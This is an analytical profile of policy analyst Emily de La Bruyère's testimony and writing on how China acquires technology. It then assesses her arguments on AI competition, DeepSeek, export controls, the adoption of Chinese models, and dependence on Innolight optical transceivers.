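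De La Bruyère turned to the next generation of mobile networks in *Wiring a 6G World* (2023). China introduced three 6G standards at the ITU in July 2024, according to ORCA, but whether equipment makers use them will matter more than who proposed them. Beijing remains interested in standards. Its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 contains 109 major projects, and SESEC's *China Charts 15th Five-Year Plan, Prioritizing Tech, Green Growth, and Opening Up* (2026) argues that carrying them out will require standards.

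Most of China's visible work on AI standards is domestic. In December 2024 the government launched a 41-member committee on AI standards, with members from Baidu and Peking University, and its action plan for that year included pilot projects on generative AI. This shows that Beijing wants to start early, but it isn't evidence that other countries will follow. 5G may also be a poor guide to how AI standards will develop. Phones and masts have to share a radio design, which makes patents on that design so valuable. Many AI standards instead deal with vocabulary, testing or risk management, and a company could follow all of those without paying Huawei anything.

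## What has she advised Congress, and what does she say about AI?

De La Bruyère has told Congress to worry less about keeping American technology out of China and more about keeping Chinese companies out of the American market. She expects China to get most new technology, including AI, whatever Washington does, and thinks the country that uses it most widely will win. Cheap Chinese AI models have since spread among American companies, much as she warned. But she probably underrates export controls, and her remedies would cost a great deal.

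She first testified in March 2020, before the Senate Banking Committee. She has since appeared before the USCC in 2020, 2023 and February 2025, the Senate small-business committee in July 2025 and a House Judiciary subcommittee in January 2026. She says she has also testified before the House Select Committee on China, but this seems to be based on a written statement that she and Picarsic submitted in July 2023.

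Her biographies mention no paid or formal advisory post in government, though Horizon Advisory's unnamed government clients may include US agencies.

### How China acquires technology

In *Innovation in the Crosshairs* (2025), her testimony to the small-business committee, de La Bruyère said that China steals technology but gets much of what it wants legally. Chinese companies and funds "Go Out" to buy foreign start-ups, take stakes in them and hire their engineers. They also file lawsuits that force opponents to disclose documents. Beijing uses its huge market and cheap suppliers to "Bring In" foreign factories, laboratories and data.

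One of her cases is Terrafugia, a struggling American flying-car company that had worked with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The Chinese carmaker Geely bought it in 2017, and part of its operations and intellectual property reportedly moved to China. Smaller investments, such as a minority stake or money put into a fund that someone else manages, can escape US screening altogether. On this gap, she cited *The Weaponization of Capital*, a 2022 FDD paper she wrote with Picarsic about Chinese private equity and venture capital.

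Her main example of "Bring In" is less convincing. In the early 2000s the drug company Eli Lilly set up an outsourcing business in a Shanghai technology park and moved some research there. Other multinationals followed, and some of their employees left to found Chinese competitors. But employees also leave companies in Boston to found competitors. The Chinese government's incentives helped bring the laboratories to Shanghai, as she says, but she doesn't count what Lilly gained from years of cheaper research.

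She also cited an estimate that Chinese theft costs the United States up to $600 billion a year, but said the estimate missed the point. If she is right about the legal routes, even perfect security against spies would leave most of the problem unsolved.

The second half of her argument is about what China does with the technology. Bell Labs in New Jersey made the first practical solar cell, but by her figures China now owns about 90 percent of the solar supply chain and so decides where the technology goes next. Her telecommunications example is weaker. In *Made in China 2025* (2025), her testimony to the USCC on the Chinese plan of that name, she described the plan's telecoms goals, then claimed that China had "infiltrated basically the entire U.S. telecommunications network". Her source was a newspaper article about hackers, who can break into a network they didn't build.

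### The graphite example

At the USCC hearing, de La Bruyère used graphite, a critical material for batteries, to show how market share turns into political influence. China made about 65 percent of the world's graphite in 2015. By 2025 its output had roughly quadrupled and its share had risen to about 80 percent, which lets it set prices.

American graphite producers asked for duties on subsidized Chinese graphite, and American battery makers opposed the duties because they wanted to keep buying it cheaply. This is probably her best example, because the companies' own interests explain their positions without any hidden influence from Beijing.

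She doesn't mention that her figures also imply growth outside China. If Chinese output quadrupled while China's share rose from 65 to 80 percent, output in the rest of the world must have grown by roughly 85 percent. So Chinese competition slowed other producers' growth in a booming market but did not stop it. The figures don't show whether those producers can supply the grades that battery makers need.

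Washington had planned to deny tax credits to batteries containing Chinese graphite, then delayed the rule for two years. De La Bruyère told the commissioners that the delay had shown investors that Washington wasn't serious, and that "nothing happened in the market" as a result. But she spoke only about nine months after the delay. That is very little time to finance and build a graphite plant, so the lack of new capacity is weak evidence of whether gradual measures work.

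### Closing the American market

The first remedy she gave the USCC was to revoke China's permanent normal trade relations, which give Chinese goods the same low tariffs as goods from most other countries. She said high tariffs could also work if they covered goods that Chinese companies make abroad. The official record, *Hearing on Made in China 2025* (2025), shows that she said yes when Commissioner Aaron Friedberg asked whether she was suggesting "extruding China from the current international trading system".

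She acknowledged that her approach would cause "significant short-term harm" to American consumers and producers, but she did not estimate the harm or say how long it would last. She argued that gradual measures had failed and left no alternative. The trade-status proposal was less radical to the commission than it sounds, because the commission had already recommended it.

Another witness, Tim Khang of the intelligence company Strider Technologies, wanted a much narrower policy for universities. He proposed disclosure rules for research with fewer than 100 institutions tied to the Chinese military, and said banning all research with China "would be insane."

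De La Bruyère is more cautious about subsidies. She thinks Washington is bad at choosing companies and should instead provide energy, skilled workers, lighter regulation and industrial zones. She makes exceptions for goods with immediate security uses, and for raw materials and early-stage components, because a subsidized American factory that buys its inputs from China still depends on China.

In July 2025 she also proposed that any American company lose access to federal contracts and tax credits if it keeps data, research or production in China, invests in Chinese companies or licenses technology with them. In her January 2026 testimony on transportation, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Embedded Threats* (2026), she proposed extending the penalty to any company that uses Chinese components.

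Taken literally, that would cover a large part of American industry, including Google and Nvidia, which buy parts from a Chinese supplier she often names. The threat might push them to switch suppliers, but if they couldn't do so quickly, the government would lose access to some of the companies it most needs for AI.

Her remarks on allies have varied. At the USCC hearing she said the United States had to "play hardball", with short-term penalties for allies that did not go along. Four months later she and Picarsic wrote *The need for alliances in US tech denial strategy* (2025) for the Hinrich Foundation. They argued that allies would want other markets and suppliers before giving up China's, and that the punitive tariffs of April 2025 had been "counterproductive in most allied capitals". By January 2026 she was again asking Congress to "compel" allies through trade deals.

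The two approaches don't strictly contradict each other, since both use access to the American market, the first as a threat and the second as a reward. The tariffs may have briefly changed her emphasis, or she and Picarsic may have written more gently for a foundation that promotes trade. Either way, their account of the tariffs is a good reason to doubt that such threats work.

### Her argument about AI

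De La Bruyère's views on AI come from the same theory. She and Picarsic set them out in *What DeepSeek taught us about the gaps in US tech strategy*, published by the Hinrich Foundation in February 2025. DeepSeek, then a little-known Chinese start-up, had just released a free chatbot that they judged as good as the best American ones. They wrote that the company had complied with US export controls and used a fraction of the usual number of chips.

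They concluded that technology denial had pushed Chinese companies to do more with older, cheaper hardware. If a competitor can catch up this way, inventing something first brings only a short lead. The lasting advantage then goes to the country with the electricity, factories and minerals to use AI throughout its economy. They still called technology denial "a valid element" of policy, but wanted market protection to come first.

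At the USCC hearing that month, de La Bruyère had described one of the workarounds. Chip makers can improve performance by stacking chips or packing them closely together, which does not require the most advanced factories. She said China had more than half the market for this technique, known as advanced packaging, but gave no source.

In October 2025, she and Picarsic wrote in the Daily Caller article *China Could Win AI Fight* that China was competing to spread its technology cheaply and did not need to have the best. If it succeeded, they argued, people everywhere would use Chinese AI platforms that favored Chinese robots, drones and taxis, and Beijing could influence how social-media feeds rank information. They wanted Washington to protect the home market, and they wanted American companies to embrace open source so that other businesses would build on American technology.

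Chinese companies could also download open American models, but releasing them is consistent with her view that secrecy won't keep technology from reaching China.

It is less clear why AI should follow the pattern of solar panels. In her July testimony, de La Bruyère accepted that being first can be decisive in a few "paradigm-shifting domains" such as materials science, but didn't explain why AI isn't one of them. Many people in the field think it could be. David Lin of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology-policy group, told the USCC that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work, would gain influence over economies, politics and supply chains.

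When a commissioner asked about AGI, Hanna Dohmen, a researcher at Georgetown University, answered that the first country to adopt a technology widely also has an advantage, which is closer to de La Bruyère's position. The commissioner did not ask de La Bruyère the question. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher who testified to the House Select Committee, supports her view of Beijing's goals. He said that Chinese policymakers want to use AI and aren't aiming for AGI, though Lin pointed out that DeepSeek is.

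In these statements on AI, de La Bruyère warns about AI that works as Beijing wants. She does not discuss misalignment, the danger that an AI system will pursue goals its developers did not intend. She asks for a "permissive regulatory environment" in the United States and for rules that would let American technology companies combine to match China's scale.

### Did export controls fail?

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built a very good model despite export controls, but its success didn't show how good the model would have been without them. Tim Fist, a technology-policy researcher, told a House hearing in April 2025 that DeepSeek's founder had called the chip embargo his main problem. In June, De La Bruyère and Picarsic partly conceded this by writing that China still depended on Nvidia's products and calling for updated export restrictions.

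They also overstated how close the race was. On September 30, 2025, three days before their Daily Caller article, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a comparison of DeepSeek with leading American models. Jack Burnham, de La Bruyère's colleague at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, reported that DeepSeek still lagged and had major security flaws, in an article listed on the foundation's *Artificial intelligence* page. As of December 2026, American companies still have the strongest models, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind.

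Export controls are only one possible reason for that lead. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told the House Select Committee that China was weak in capital and talent as well as semiconductors. At the same hearing, Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, another think tank, urged Congress to "hold the line on export controls", according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026). A few months' lead matters a lot to someone who expects AGI soon but much less to de La Bruyère, so part of this dispute is about what AI will become.

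In October 2025 she and Picarsic cited DeepSeek's use of distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) as proof that OpenAI's strategy of innovating first would fail. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported.

If the agencies are right, this supports her view that China can take technology through ordinary commercial access. But it weakens the lesson she and Picarsic drew in February 2025, because part of DeepSeek's efficiency may have come from American work. It also suggests that Washington could slow Chinese companies by limiting their access to the best American models as well as chips.

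### Are Chinese models spreading?

She has been more right about adoption. Pottinger and Tobin (2026) wrote that American executives had barely noticed Chinese models before 2025, but that Airbnb, Coinbase, DoorDash and many other companies now used them. Matt Pottinger chairs FDD's China program, so he isn't an independent source. But the Republican chairs of two House committees described the same trend in November 2026, according to The Record, and said companies chose the models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customize. She had stressed the same advantages.

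Adoption doesn't give Beijing the control she predicts, though. These models are open-weight, so a company can download one and run it on its own computers, where the developer can't switch it off or automatically see the data it processes. The model could still have a hidden flaw, and a company that builds its products around Chinese models may come to need the next version.

Chinese authorities have reportedly talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about restricting foreign access to some models, according to Hsu in *China's AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don't Panic*. Restrictions would give Beijing some leverage over foreign users but would also push them toward other suppliers.

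### Innolight and the data centers

De La Bruyère's case for dependence is stronger when it comes to hardware. Innolight, a company in Suzhou, makes optical transceivers, small modules that turn electrical signals into light and back so data can travel through fiber. One cluster of Nvidia's GB200 chips needs nearly 18,500 of them, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026).

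In July 2025 she told senators that Innolight used both of China's routes to technology. Its founder had worked in the United States and returned to China in 2008 through a government talent program. The Suzhou government and a venture-capital firm with a presence in California backed the company, and Alphabet's growth fund later invested. She said Google and Amazon were reportedly among its main customers.

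The Pentagon came to a similar view of the company. In October 2025, Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg recommended adding Innolight and a Chinese competitor, Eoptolink, to the department's list of Chinese military companies. In their February 2026 Real Clear Defense article, *Electro-Industrial Stack Vulnerabilities*, De La Bruyère and Picarsic urged the Pentagon to complete the listing. The Pentagon listed Innolight on June 8, 2026. Their article came after Feinberg's recommendation, so it can't have started the process, and there is no public evidence that her July testimony did. Innolight disputed the designation, Electronics360 reported.

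The listing has a limited legal effect. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) explains that the Pentagon can no longer sign contracts with listed companies and, from June 30, 2027, can't buy goods that include their products. But the second rule exempts components, so the Pentagon might still be able to buy a server containing Innolight modules. The list also covers companies that contribute to military-civil fusion, so a listing doesn't mean the Pentagon has found that a company's products are used for spying.

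De La Bruyère and Picarsic wrote that a manufacturer could hide a kill switch in a transceiver's firmware or use it to put malicious code into AI training systems. They cited no case of either. She was less careful before the House subcommittee in January, when she said of Chinese technology in transportation, "As I speak, Beijing is monitoring which Americans are moving where." She gave no source, and her evidence was that Chinese sensors and other components were in American airports, roads and vehicles and could collect data. That is a reason to investigate the components, but it doesn't show that Beijing is receiving the data.

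Her market figures also call for caution. She told the subcommittee that Innolight had more than 10 percent of the world market for optical transceivers. Two weeks later she and Picarsic wrote that Innolight and Eoptolink together had over 60 percent. Electronics360 puts Innolight at about 27 percent of the data-center market. The estimates may cover different kinds of transceiver, but she and Picarsic didn't say so.

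The dependence is also mutual. Innolight made 90 percent of its 2025 revenue outside China, according to The Wire China's *Company in the News*, so cutting off its American customers would badly hurt one of China's industrial champions. That makes a deliberate cutoff less likely in peacetime, though perhaps not in a war.

In 2026, the Trump administration was reportedly drafting a ban on imports of Chinese transceivers. The Federal Communications Commission, which would probably carry it out, had not announced one by September, according to Arnold & Porter's *FCC's Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026). A ban would be close to what de La Bruyère wants, but it could slow construction of the data centers that American AI needs. Transceivers are already scarce. Most of their advanced lasers come from outside China, but Cignal AI's *FCC Ban on New Chinese Optical Modules* (2026) warns that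 factories outside China lack the capacity to assemble and test enough transceivers. It estimates that Fabrinet, a non-Chinese manufacturer, would need years to replace Innolight and its main Chinese competitors.
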